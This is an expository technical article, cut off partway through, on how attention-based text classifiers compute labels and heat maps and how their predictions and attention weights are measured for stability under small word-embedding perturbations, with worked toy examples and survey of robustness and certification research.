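# Stability of attention and predictions under small embedding perturbations in text classifiers

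## How an attention-based classifier produces a label and a heat map

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. People use these programs to sort reviews into positive and negative, flag spam and hate speech, or grade a patient's surgical risk from clinical notes. Neural classifiers turn the words into vectors (lists of numbers) and use these to compute a probability for each label. Many contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each word that sets how much the word counts. A developer can shade each word by its weight, darker for heavier, and show the user this heat map as the reason for the label.

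The label and the heat map both depend on the word vectors, so a change to the vectors that is too small to alter the text's meaning can still change the label, the heat map, or both.

### From a sentence to a label

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the classifier's computation in a form that *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reuses to study stable attention. The computation starts with a table that has one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Each row is that word's embedding, and training sets its numbers. A sentence enters as a series of vectors, each with a 1 at its word's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by the table picks out the right rows. Many classifiers also split rare words into pieces, so "token" means either a word or a piece.

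An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one vector $h_t$ of length $m$ for each token $t$. The embedding of "brilliant" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state usually varies because most encoders add information from the surrounding tokens. A recurrent network does this by reading the tokens in order and updating a running state. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) makes one such pass from each end of the sentence and joins the two results. The transformer, the other common encoder, uses attention instead of a running state.

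Next the classifier computes an attention score for each token. Two formulas are common. Additive scoring, which Jain and Wallace credit to Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), passes the hidden state through a small neural network:

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

Scaled dot-product scoring, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, multiplies the hidden state directly with a second vector:

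$$s_t = \frac{h_t \cdot Q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters, and the query $Q$ is a vector that the model compares the tokens with. In question answering, $Q$ represents the question. A plain classifier has no question, so its designers can leave the query out. For instance, the classifier for game reviews in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) uses the score $\tanh(W h_t + b)$. Taken literally, that formula keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another.

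If the components of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $m$, so at $m = 64$ its standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large leave the next step, the softmax, with almost no gradient for training. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ brings the standard deviation back to 1.

The softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

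$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1, so they form a distribution over the tokens. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

The classifier then adds up the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight, and an output layer with parameters $\theta$ reduces the sum to a logit, the raw score for a label:

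$$z = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

In the right-hand form, $\theta \cdot h_t$ is what token $t$ would contribute to the logit if it had all the weight, and the attention weight scales that contribution down. With two labels, the classifier needs only one logit, $z$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ into the probability of "positive", and the label is "positive" when $z$ is above 0. With more labels, the classifier computes one logit per label and applies a softmax to them.

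*Benchmarking Logistic Regression, SVM, and LightGBM Against BiLSTM with Attention* (2026) describes a small network for classifying Indonesian product reviews, with a vocabulary of 13,600 tokens, 64 numbers per embedding and hidden states of length 256. Of its 1,481,155 parameters, 870,400 (more than half) are in the embedding table and 257 are in the attention layer, one for each component of the hidden state plus a constant.

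### A toy classifier

A film-review classifier with one attention layer might process the sentence "dull but brilliant" and produce attention scores of 2.0, 0 and 2.1, with the tokens contributing −4, 0 and +4 to the logit.

| Token | Attention score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Contribution | Weight × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.446 | −4 | −1.785 |
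| but | 0 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| brilliant | 2.1 | 8.166 | 0.493 | +4 | +1.973 |

The last column sums to a logit of 0.19, which gives a probability of 0.547 for "positive", so the classifier narrowly chooses that label. The contributions of "dull" and "brilliant" are equal and opposite, so the label depends entirely on which word has the higher attention score. The two scores differ by 0.1.

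On the heat map, "brilliant" is darkest, "dull" is nearly as dark, and "but" is almost blank. Attention weights are never negative, so the shading cannot show that "dull" counted against the label.

### One attention layer or many heads

In the toy classifier, three weights directly connect the hidden states to the label. BERT is more complicated. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained this transformer on large amounts of unlabelled text so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. Its vocabulary has 30,000 word pieces. Each token enters the network as the sum of three embeddings: one for the token, one for its position, and one for the segment of text it belongs to. The base version then processes these vectors through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

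*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) explains that an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. For each token, the head takes the scaled dot product of that token's query with every token's key, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The weighted sum of the value vectors then goes into the token's next representation. One head therefore produces a separate attention distribution for every token, whereas the toy classifier produces one for the whole sentence.

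BERT adds a classification marker at the start of the text and a separator at the end, so "dull but brilliant" becomes five tokens if each word is a single piece. Each head then has 25 attention weights, for a total of 3,600 across the 144 heads, compared with three in the toy example. The developer adds an output layer, with one row of parameters per label, that predicts the label from the classification marker's final vector. Transformers also have residual connections, which add the input of each attention step to its output, so part of a token's information reaches later layers regardless of the attention weights.

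None of these distributions produces the label on its own. Anyone who wants a heat map from BERT has to pick a layer, pick a head or average over several, and decide which token's distribution to display. The two markers add a complication, because the user didn't type them but *What Does BERT Look At?* reports that they play an important role in BERT's attention.

Some designs combine the two arrangements. *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (Zia and Malik, 2026) adds a BiLSTM to DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and puts a single attention layer on top. This last layer again yields one weight per position, but each position already holds the output of many attention heads and two recurrent passes.

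### Classifiers and heat maps in 2026

BERT's descendants are still in everyday use. The best known are RoBERTa, which classifies the same way as BERT but was trained longer on more data, and DeBERTa, which scores a token's content and position separately. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, written for practitioners, Roitman (2026) describes BERT-style encoders as the oldest and most established family of fast decision models, and gives their time per classification as 5 to 50 milliseconds. Roitman lists content moderation, fraud detection and customer-support triage among the uses of fast decision models in general.

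Alternatively, a developer can write the task and the text into a prompt for a large language model, then read the label off the generated text or, where the provider exposes them, the token probabilities, as *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared this approach with fine-tuned encoders on four standard sentiment and topic benchmarks. The encoders were competitive in accuracy and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the accuracy result may not hold today.

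Simpler methods are also still in use, and are sometimes more accurate. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model to grade surgical risk from clinical notes. It graded 78.0 percent of 4,899 test cases correctly, compared with 81.5 percent for XGBoost, which combines decision trees and doesn't use attention.

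Attention heat maps are used most naturally where someone has to justify a decision. Chen and colleagues averaged the attention weights in their model's last layer over all heads, merged word pieces into phrases, and mapped the 30 phrase pairs with the highest attention. *A deep learning fusion network trained with medical records and laryngoscopic images* presents a system for early diagnosis of throat cancer, in which darker shading on the medical record marks what the developers call the model's level of attention. Words such as "hoarseness" are shaded dark, and the developers present the shading as a way to build clinicians' trust. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) goes furthest, treating a hate-speech classifier's attention as the explanation of its decision.

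Other developers have an attention layer but don't use it to make the heat map. Zia and Malik took their word highlights from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists attention weights as one of several ways to score tokens, alongside LIME, gradients, Shapley values (averages of a token's effect over many combinations of tokens), and deleting or masking words to see how the output changes.

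### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers have disputed since at least 2019 whether attention weights show which words produced a classifier's prediction. Jain and Wallace give the example of a long complaint about a film, to which a BiLSTM assigned a 0.01 probability of being "positive". The heat map darkly shades "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time", and a reader will naturally conclude that this word produced the prediction.

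Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that this kind of example conflates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. On their account, a heat map amounts to a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the model, and that claim may be false even if the shaded words look sensible.

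Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the heat map than without it, because nice-looking explanations would go with correct labels. Yet the map would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence that a heat map is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out.

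A user who relies on both the label and the heat map needs to know whether a small change in the embeddings would change the label, and whether it would change the heat map, which serves as the explanation for the label.

The label and the heat map can fail together. Hu and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "This film is just plain horrible", which it labelled negative with 99.9 percent probability. When they replaced "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible", the classifier labelled the sentence positive with 59.2 percent probability, and the heat map also shifted.

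The explanation for a label can also change while the label stays the same. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, swapped a few words in a news item about Romania and an American air base. The classifier still labelled it "World", and its confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the words' importance scores before and after the swap were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). Those scores came from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, not from attention weights. One of the swaps also replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which is hard to accept as preserving the meaning.

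## What counts as a small change to a word embedding

Many stability studies change a classifier's word embeddings directly and leave the text as it is, rather than swapping words such as "film" and "movie". The researcher adds a vector, called an embedding perturbation, to one or more of the embeddings the classifier has looked up, then runs the rest of the computation as usual. The vector can have any length and direction, so "small" needs a definition.

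### Tokens, norm, radius and direction

If $e_1, \dots, e_T$ are the embeddings of a text with $T$ tokens, the classifier receives $e_t + r_t$ in place of each $e_t$. The usual definition joins the added vectors into one long vector $r$ and requires

$$\lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the radius and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a norm, a rule for measuring size. Most of this work uses the L2 norm, which is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared components. The maximum norm looks only at the largest component. The two can differ a lot when a vector has many components. Adding 0.002 to each of the 768 numbers in a BERT embedding gives a perturbation with a maximum norm of 0.002 and an L2 norm of 0.055.

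The researcher also has to decide which tokens to perturb. Hu and colleagues add noise to one token's embedding. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join the perturbations for all the words into one vector and limit its length, so a larger change to one word leaves less room for changes to the others. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, add the same vector to every token and limit the length of that single vector, so the total perturbation grows with the length of the text. Over 25 tokens, the total is five times as long as the single vector.

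When all the words in a text share one limit on the perturbation, the same radius allows a larger change per word in a shorter text. Miyato and colleagues found that a radius of 5 worked well on film reviews that average 239 words, which allows 0.32 per word if the change is spread evenly. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, used the same radius for review snippets that average about 20 words, which allows 1.12 per word. The change doesn't have to be spread evenly, and most of it may fall on one or two words.

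The last choice is the direction. A random perturbation is noise, usually Gaussian. A worst-case perturbation is the one within the radius that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Finding it exactly is intractable for a neural network, so Miyato and colleagues approximate it with the gradient $g$, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the correct label rises as each embedding component rises. Stepping the full radius against the gradient gives

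$$r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Other methods take several shorter steps and pull $r$ back inside the radius whenever it strays out.

Direction can matter far more than length. Gao and Oates fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and it classified 92.9 percent of the evaluation sentences correctly. Adding one random vector of length 0.2 to every token left accuracy at 93.1 percent. A vector of at most the same length, which they had optimised to raise the classifier's loss, cut it to 58.5 percent. (In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient.)

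### Why researchers normalise embeddings first

If the perturbation radius is fixed, training can make a classifier more resistant to perturbations by enlarging its embeddings, without making it smoother in any useful sense. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and the radius is 0.5. If training multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the classifier's outputs on unperturbed text stay the same, but a perturbation of 0.5 is now a twentieth of an embedding's length instead of half.

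Miyato and colleagues close the loophole by rescaling the embeddings before they add anything:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance are computed separately for each component over the vocabulary, with more weight on common words. Each component then has variance 1, so an embedding with 256 components has a typical length of $\sqrt{256} = 16$. A perturbation at the radius of 5 moves each word by 2 percent of this length if it is spread evenly over a 239-word review, or moves a single word by 31 percent if it is concentrated there.

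*Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) sets the radius to a fraction $\alpha$ of the input's typical length, which is $\sqrt{D}$ for a joined, normalised input with $D$ components. At $\alpha = 1$ the perturbation is about as long as the input and could change the meaning, so $\alpha$ has to be well below 1. For the 239-word review, a radius of 5 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.02.

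*Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) describes a different kind of relative change, which multiplies each component by a number close to 1. Large components then change more than small ones, and a component of 0 doesn't change.

Normalising also makes models easier to compare. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that embedding lengths vary between words and between models, and that the variation is larger in models with billions of parameters. Its training method therefore perturbs normalised embeddings.

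### What a radius of 0.002 can mean

In one example, Hu and colleagues perturb a BERT embedding with noise that they write as $\mathcal{N}(0, \delta I)$, with $\delta = 0.002$, so each of the 768 components gets its own Gaussian noise with mean 0. By the usual convention, $\delta$ is the variance of that noise. But they call $\delta$ a "radius", which suggests something more like a standard deviation, and they don't say which they mean.

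The length of such noise is close to its standard deviation times $\sqrt{768}$, or 27.7, and with this many components it rarely strays more than a few percent from that value. The two readings give

$$0.002 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.055 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{0.002 \times 768} \approx 1.24$$

so one is 22 times as long as the other.

Whether either is small depends on how long BERT's embeddings are and how far apart they lie. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured both in BERT's embedding table, before BERT adds the position and segment embeddings. The last two columns below give the noise as a share of the neighbour distances they measured.

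| Word's frequency rank | Mean embedding length | Mean distance to 3 nearest neighbours | Noise of 0.055 | Noise of 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 7% | 161% |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 6% | 133% |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 5% | 107% |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 4% | 95% |

If $\delta$ is the standard deviation, the noise is about 4 to 6 percent as long as the embedding and covers a small part of the distance to the nearest words. If $\delta$ is the variance, the noise is about as long as the embedding. Hu and colleagues also test values of $\delta$ up to 0.05, where the noise has length 1.4 if $\delta$ is the standard deviation and 6.2 if it is the variance. They use the same values for recurrent networks with 300-dimensional embeddings, where the noise is 1.6 times shorter because the embeddings have fewer components.

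The variance reading seems likelier, judging by their example, in which the noise turned "This film is just plain horrible" from 99.9 percent negative to 99.9 percent positive. Gao and Oates, using the same size of BERT, perturbed the embedding of every item in the vocabulary with its own random vector of length 0.2, and accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 92.9 to 92.4 percent. Noise of length 0.055 on a single token therefore seems unlikely to reverse a near-certain prediction. This evidence is not conclusive, because it rests on one example and the two classifiers were trained separately and have different output layers.

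Random noise of length 1.24 almost certainly leaves an embedding closer to its original word than to a neighbour 0.77 away, even though the noise is longer than the distance between the two words. The embedding ends up closer to the neighbour only if the noise's component in the neighbour's direction exceeds half that distance, or 0.385. Under the variance reading, that component has a standard deviation of 0.045, so 0.385 is more than eight standard deviations. A worst-case perturbation of the same length could move the embedding all the way to the neighbour and past it.

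Gao and Oates measure a perturbation by how many of a token's five nearest neighbours stay the same after it, rather than by its raw length. On SST-2, their optimised vector of length 0.2 preserved 83.5 percent of these neighbours. The change was modest by that measure, but it reduced accuracy to 58.5 percent.

Two words can be close by any of these measures and still differ in meaning. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline classifier, because a language model learns that both adjectives fit the same nouns. A radius large enough to include a synonym may therefore also include an antonym.

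### Synonyms, misspellings and paraphrases

Changes to the text itself move embeddings in jumps. Replacing "film" with "movie" swaps one row of the embedding table for another, so the word pair fixes the jump's length and direction, and the jump can't be scaled down. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a substitution as a large perturbation specific to the word pair, and contrasts it with 0.5, which it gives as the normal setting in training on embedding perturbations.

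A misspelling can be harder to express as an added vector. BERT may split a misspelled word into several pieces, which adds tokens to the text and shifts every later token. The original text has no embeddings at the extra positions to add a vector to. A paraphrase can change both the number and the order of words. Classifiers encounter misspellings and paraphrases in everyday use, but a ball around the original embeddings describes neither well.

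### Perturbations that point at real words

Sato and colleagues keep the continuous perturbation but restrict its direction. For a word with embedding $w$, they take its ten nearest neighbours $w_k$ and compute a vector of length 1 pointing at each. The perturbation must be a weighted sum of these:

$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\lVert w_k - w \rVert_2}, \qquad r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$$

The gradient then determines the weights $\alpha_k$ that raise the loss most, subject to a limit on their size. A person can read the neighbour with the largest weight as a proposed substitution.

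In a positive review, the method moved "better" towards "worse". For the unrestricted perturbation, Sato and colleagues had to look for the word with the closest direction, and the result made no sense, with the end-of-text marker moving towards "Analyze". The unrestricted vectors barely lined up with the direction of any word.

This restriction does not ensure that the perturbed embedding matches a word. A perturbation toward a word usually stops short of it or overshoots, and a sum of ten directions may point between words. Barham and Feizi (2019) add in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* that the weights can be negative, which moves the embedding away from a neighbour. The radius also limits the norm of the weights, not the length of $r$. For example, if two neighbours lie in the same direction and each has a weight of 1, the norm of the weights is 1.41 but the word moves by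 2. Sato and colleagues used a radius of 15 for their method and 5 for the unrestricted one, so these numbers are not comparable.

Barham and Feizi's stricter version keeps only the largest perturbations in a text and projects each onto the direction of a single neighbour. They compared the methods by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Average perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews, 122.5 for unrestricted perturbations, 123.9 for Sato and colleagues' method and 119.0 for the stricter version.

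Moving a word's embedding toward that of another real word can still change the meaning. A classifier that changes its label when "better" becomes "worse" is working correctly, and a test that counts this as instability is faulty.

### The objection that a perturbed embedding is not text

BERT's token embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. No other point in that space corresponds to a token, so no typed text can produce the embedding of "film" plus 0.055 of noise. Miyato and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, writing that an adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They proposed the method only as a way to regularise a classifier, that is, to discourage it from fitting its training data too closely. If nobody can enter a perturbed embedding, it isn't obvious why the classifier's response to one matters.

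One argument for perturbing embeddings is that the perturbation is a convenient stand-in for a word substitution. A researcher needs only a gradient to compute an embedding perturbation, but can't take the gradient of a word swap. There are also too many possible swaps to try them all. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) gives the count as $(n+1)^m$ for $m$ words with $n$ candidate replacements each, so a twenty-word sentence with five candidates per word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions.

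If embedding perturbations were a good stand-in for word substitutions, a classifier trained to resist them would also resist word substitutions. Formento and colleagues tested this with four attack programs, which replace or alter words until the classifier's label changes. The table shows the percentage of 500 film-review snippets that BERT still classified correctly under attack.

| Training | PWWS | BERTAttack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
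|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| FreeLB++ (embedding perturbations) | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| InfoBERT (embedding perturbations) | 31.4 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 6.8 |
| DSRM (embedding perturbations) | 25.6 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| A2T (word substitutions) | 18.0 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| SemRoDe (word substitutions) | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

Training on embedding perturbations gives some robustness to word substitutions, but not much. The largest gain is about 10 points, against PWWS, and there is almost none against BERTAttack. Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of two or three points may be chance. They attribute the limited robustness to substitutions moving embeddings farther than the radius used in training. The A2T results complicate this explanation, because A2T trains on real substitutions and does no better than ordinary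 training. SemRoDe, Formento and colleagues' own method, also pushes the model to give original and substituted texts similar internal representations, and that seems to matter as much as the kind of perturbation. Altinisik and colleagues' comparison of training methods for sentiment classifiers is compatible with this. They found that changing or adding training texts gave better robustness to attack, while perturbing embeddings gave better accuracy on new, unaltered texts.

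Raising the radius doesn't solve the problem. When Formento and colleagues ran FreeLB++ for about 30 large steps and mapped each embedding back to a token, "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". Training with that many steps also made robustness worse. TextFooler doesn't always preserve meaning either. It replaced the same "majors", which refers to golf tournaments, with "commandant".

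The benefit of training on embedding perturbations seems to carry over better to word substitutions when the substitutions aren't chosen to do the most damage. Hu and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen word with its closest synonym. On all four datasets, BERT's output probabilities moved far less after training on embedding perturbations than after ordinary training. The size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the published distances exceed the measure's maximum. Embedding perturbations can also help find substitutions to try. Sato and colleagues took the word with the largest perturbation, replaced it with the word the perturbation pointed towards, and classified the new text. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the prediction for a review from negative to positive. They selected this example, but it is real text that a user could type.

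Another reply is to give up the claim about substitutions and treat the perturbation as a probe of smoothness. The perturbed point then need not correspond to text, because the aim is to learn how steeply the classifier's output changes around the text the user entered. Miyato and colleagues had a similar purpose, and Altinisik and colleagues found better accuracy on new texts, which suggests that smoothness is useful in itself. But smoothness is a local property, so a test with noise of length 0.055 is weak evidence about a word 0.77 away, 14 times as far. The model may also never have learned to handle the region in between. Li and colleagues found that rare words lie far from their neighbours, and they suspect "holes" around these words where the meaning of a point is poorly defined. Erratic behaviour in such a hole may never affect a real input.

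The third reply comes from certification, which means proving that no change within a given set alters the label. Points in the set that don't correspond to text don't invalidate the proof. If the set contains the embeddings of "film", "movie" and "picture", a proof for the whole set covers all three words, so one calculation replaces a search through quadrillions of sentences. Interval bound propagation does this by computing a range for each component of the embeddings and passing the ranges through each layer to the output.

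This is logically the strongest of the three replies, but it has practical limits. The set has to be large enough to reach the synonyms, which for BERT means distances of around 1, not 0.055. A set that large includes many points that are not words, and the proof may fail at one of them even if every real substitution is harmless. The shape of the set affects how much extra space it includes. If the original word is at (0, 0) and its synonyms are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a circle centered on the original that reaches both has an area of 3.14, the smallest square containing all three has an area of 1, and their convex hull, a triangle, has an area of 0.5.

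What counts as a small change also depends on which words are treated as synonyms. Formento and colleagues compared the replacement lists behind the four attack programs and found that any two lists shared, on average, only 1.6 to 10.4 percent of their candidates for a word. A proof that covers the replacements in one list may therefore not cover most of those in another.

Interval methods are also hard to apply to pre-trained models such as BERT because, as Altinisik and colleagues note, they require changes to the model's structure. Formento and colleagues describe certified methods in general as hard to scale to large models. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. It works with any model, and if it alters the text by swapping or masking words, it does not require a ball around the embeddings. Both methods'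 guarantees cover only the label, so attention weights can still change within the same set of perturbations.

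## How the stability of predictions and of attention is measured

A perturbation of the embeddings in "dull but brilliant" could swap the attention scores of the two adjectives, so that "dull" gets 2.1 and "brilliant" gets 2.0, and change nothing else in the toy classifier. The attention weights would then go from 0.446, 0.060 and 0.493 to 0.493, 0.060 and 0.446. The logit would fall from 0.19 to −0.19, the probability of "positive" would fall from 0.547 to 0.453, and the label would become "negative". Depending on which of the common measures is used, the size of this change ranges from under 1 percent of the possible maximum to the maximum itself.

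### Changes in the probabilities and the label

The usual measure for the output is the total variation distance (TVD). If $y$ and $y'$ are the label probabilities before and after the perturbation,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(y, y') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |y_i - y'_i|$$

TVD runs from 0 to 1. With two labels, it equals the change in the probability of either one, so the toy example has a TVD of 0.094. That change flips the label, whereas a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 in the predicted label's probability has a TVD of 0.39 and doesn't flip it. Swapping "film" and "horrible" for "movie" and "terrible" took a classifier from 99.9 percent negative to 59.2 percent positive, a TVD of 0.591 by the formula. Hu and colleagues report 0.230 for this pair and values above 20 elsewhere, so their figures must be on a different scale.

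The label-flip rate is the share of $N$ texts whose label changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i + r_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the embeddings of text $i$, $r_i$ for the perturbation and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label. If 12 of 200 texts get a new label, the flip rate is 0.06. The flip rate ignores changes in probability that leave the label the same, so a classifier whose probabilities all fall from 0.99 to 0.51 has a flip rate of 0. The flip rate also differs from the loss of accuracy. If three texts in 200 go from right to wrong and three others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 0.03.

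### The smallest perturbation that flips the label

TVD and the flip rate both require the researcher to fix the perturbation's size in advance. The alternative is to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label of a given text:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x + r) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

The result is a length of 0 or more, and a greater length means a more stable prediction. If a logit of 0.19 falls by 2 per unit of length in the steepest direction, a perturbation of about 0.095 is enough to bring it to 0, where the prediction changes.

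Researchers approximate this minimum, $\epsilon^*$, by combining projected gradient descent (PGD) with a binary search. PGD takes several short steps within a given radius to look for a perturbation that flips the label, and the binary search chooses the radius. If PGD flips the label at a radius of 1 but not at 0.5, the search tries 0.75 next, and then 0.625 if PGD succeeds at 0.75. Ten halvings narrow an initial range of 2 to about 0.002. The result is an upper bound on $\epsilon^*$ because PGD may miss a flipping perturbation that exists within a given radius.

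*Label Forensics* (2025) uses a similar search for random noise. It adds Gaussian noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes the result into text and classifies that text. If more than a chosen share of the samples (70 percent, for instance) keep the label, the search raises the noise's standard deviation. Otherwise, it lowers it.

A certified radius is a lower bound on $\epsilon^*$, since a proof rules out any change of label within that radius. It can be computed from the margin, the gap between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up. If the margin is 3 and provably shrinks by at most 10 per unit of perturbation length, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can flip the label. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this kind of bound for edits to the text and reports that ordinarily trained models get only small radii. Its method therefore rescales every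 layer during training so that no layer can amplify a change.

The unit of a certified radius varies. In *CluCERT* (2025), it is the number of words an attacker may replace, so a radius of 2 covers every version of the sentence with up to two words replaced. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the radius as a distance between embeddings in the maximum norm, and uses radii of 0.001 to 0.002 for a very small BERT. In that model's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the closest pair is 0.030 apart and the median distance to a nearest neighbour is 0.106, so the radii are 1 to 2 percent of the median distance.

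A low certified radius is weak evidence that a classifier is unstable, since the proof method may give a loose bound. If the certified radius is 0.02 and PGD finds a perturbation of size 0.7 that changes the prediction, the smallest perturbation that changes it could be anywhere between those two sizes.

### Comparing two attention distributions

Most studies of attention stability use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each of the two distributions with their average, $m = (\alpha + \alpha')/2$:

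$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha'_t \ln\frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}$$

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ depends on their order, and *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that it can be infinite if one distribution gives zero weight to a token that the other uses. JSD is symmetric and bounded. Its maximum is $\ln 2$ with natural logarithms, which Jain and Wallace give as 0.69. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) gives the range as 0 to 1, which is correct for logarithms to base 2. A JSD of 0.35 is about half the maximum with natural logarithms but about a third with base 2, so a JSD value is ambiguous unless the base is stated.

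In the toy example, the average weights are 0.470, 0.060 and 0.470, and the JSD is 0.0012, or 0.2 percent of the maximum. Yet the most heavily weighted word has changed from "brilliant" to "dull". The reason is that for small shifts JSD grows with the square of the change:

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_t \frac{(\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)^2}{m_t}$$

Two weights that are nearly equal can trade places by moving very little, and squaring makes that little smaller still.

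Top-$k$ overlap is designed for the reader who looks only at the darkest words. If $T_k(\alpha)$ is the set of the $k$ tokens with the largest weights, then in Hu and colleagues' notation

$$V_k(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{k}\,|T_k(\alpha) \cap T_k(\alpha')|$$

The top-$k$ overlap runs from 0 to 1. In the toy example it is 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 2$, so the result depends on $k$. Neither the order within the top $k$ nor the size of the weights affects it. Two unrelated rankings of $T$ tokens overlap by $k/T$ on average, so an overlap of 0.5 among the top half of the tokens is expected by chance.

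The remaining measures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation uses the weights themselves, with $\bar{\alpha} = 1/T$ as the mean of each distribution:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\alpha_t - \bar{\alpha})(\alpha'_t - \bar{\alpha})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\alpha_t - \bar{\alpha})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\alpha'_t - \bar{\alpha})^2}}$$

For the toy example, $r$ is 0.1106 divided by 0.1128, or 0.98. Flattening the attention weights has no effect on $r$. If weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217, the heat map loses much of its contrast, but $r$ is exactly 1.

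Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only the ranks. With $d_t$ as the change in token $t$'s rank, and $C$ and $D$ as the numbers of token pairs whose order stays the same or reverses,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2 - 1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

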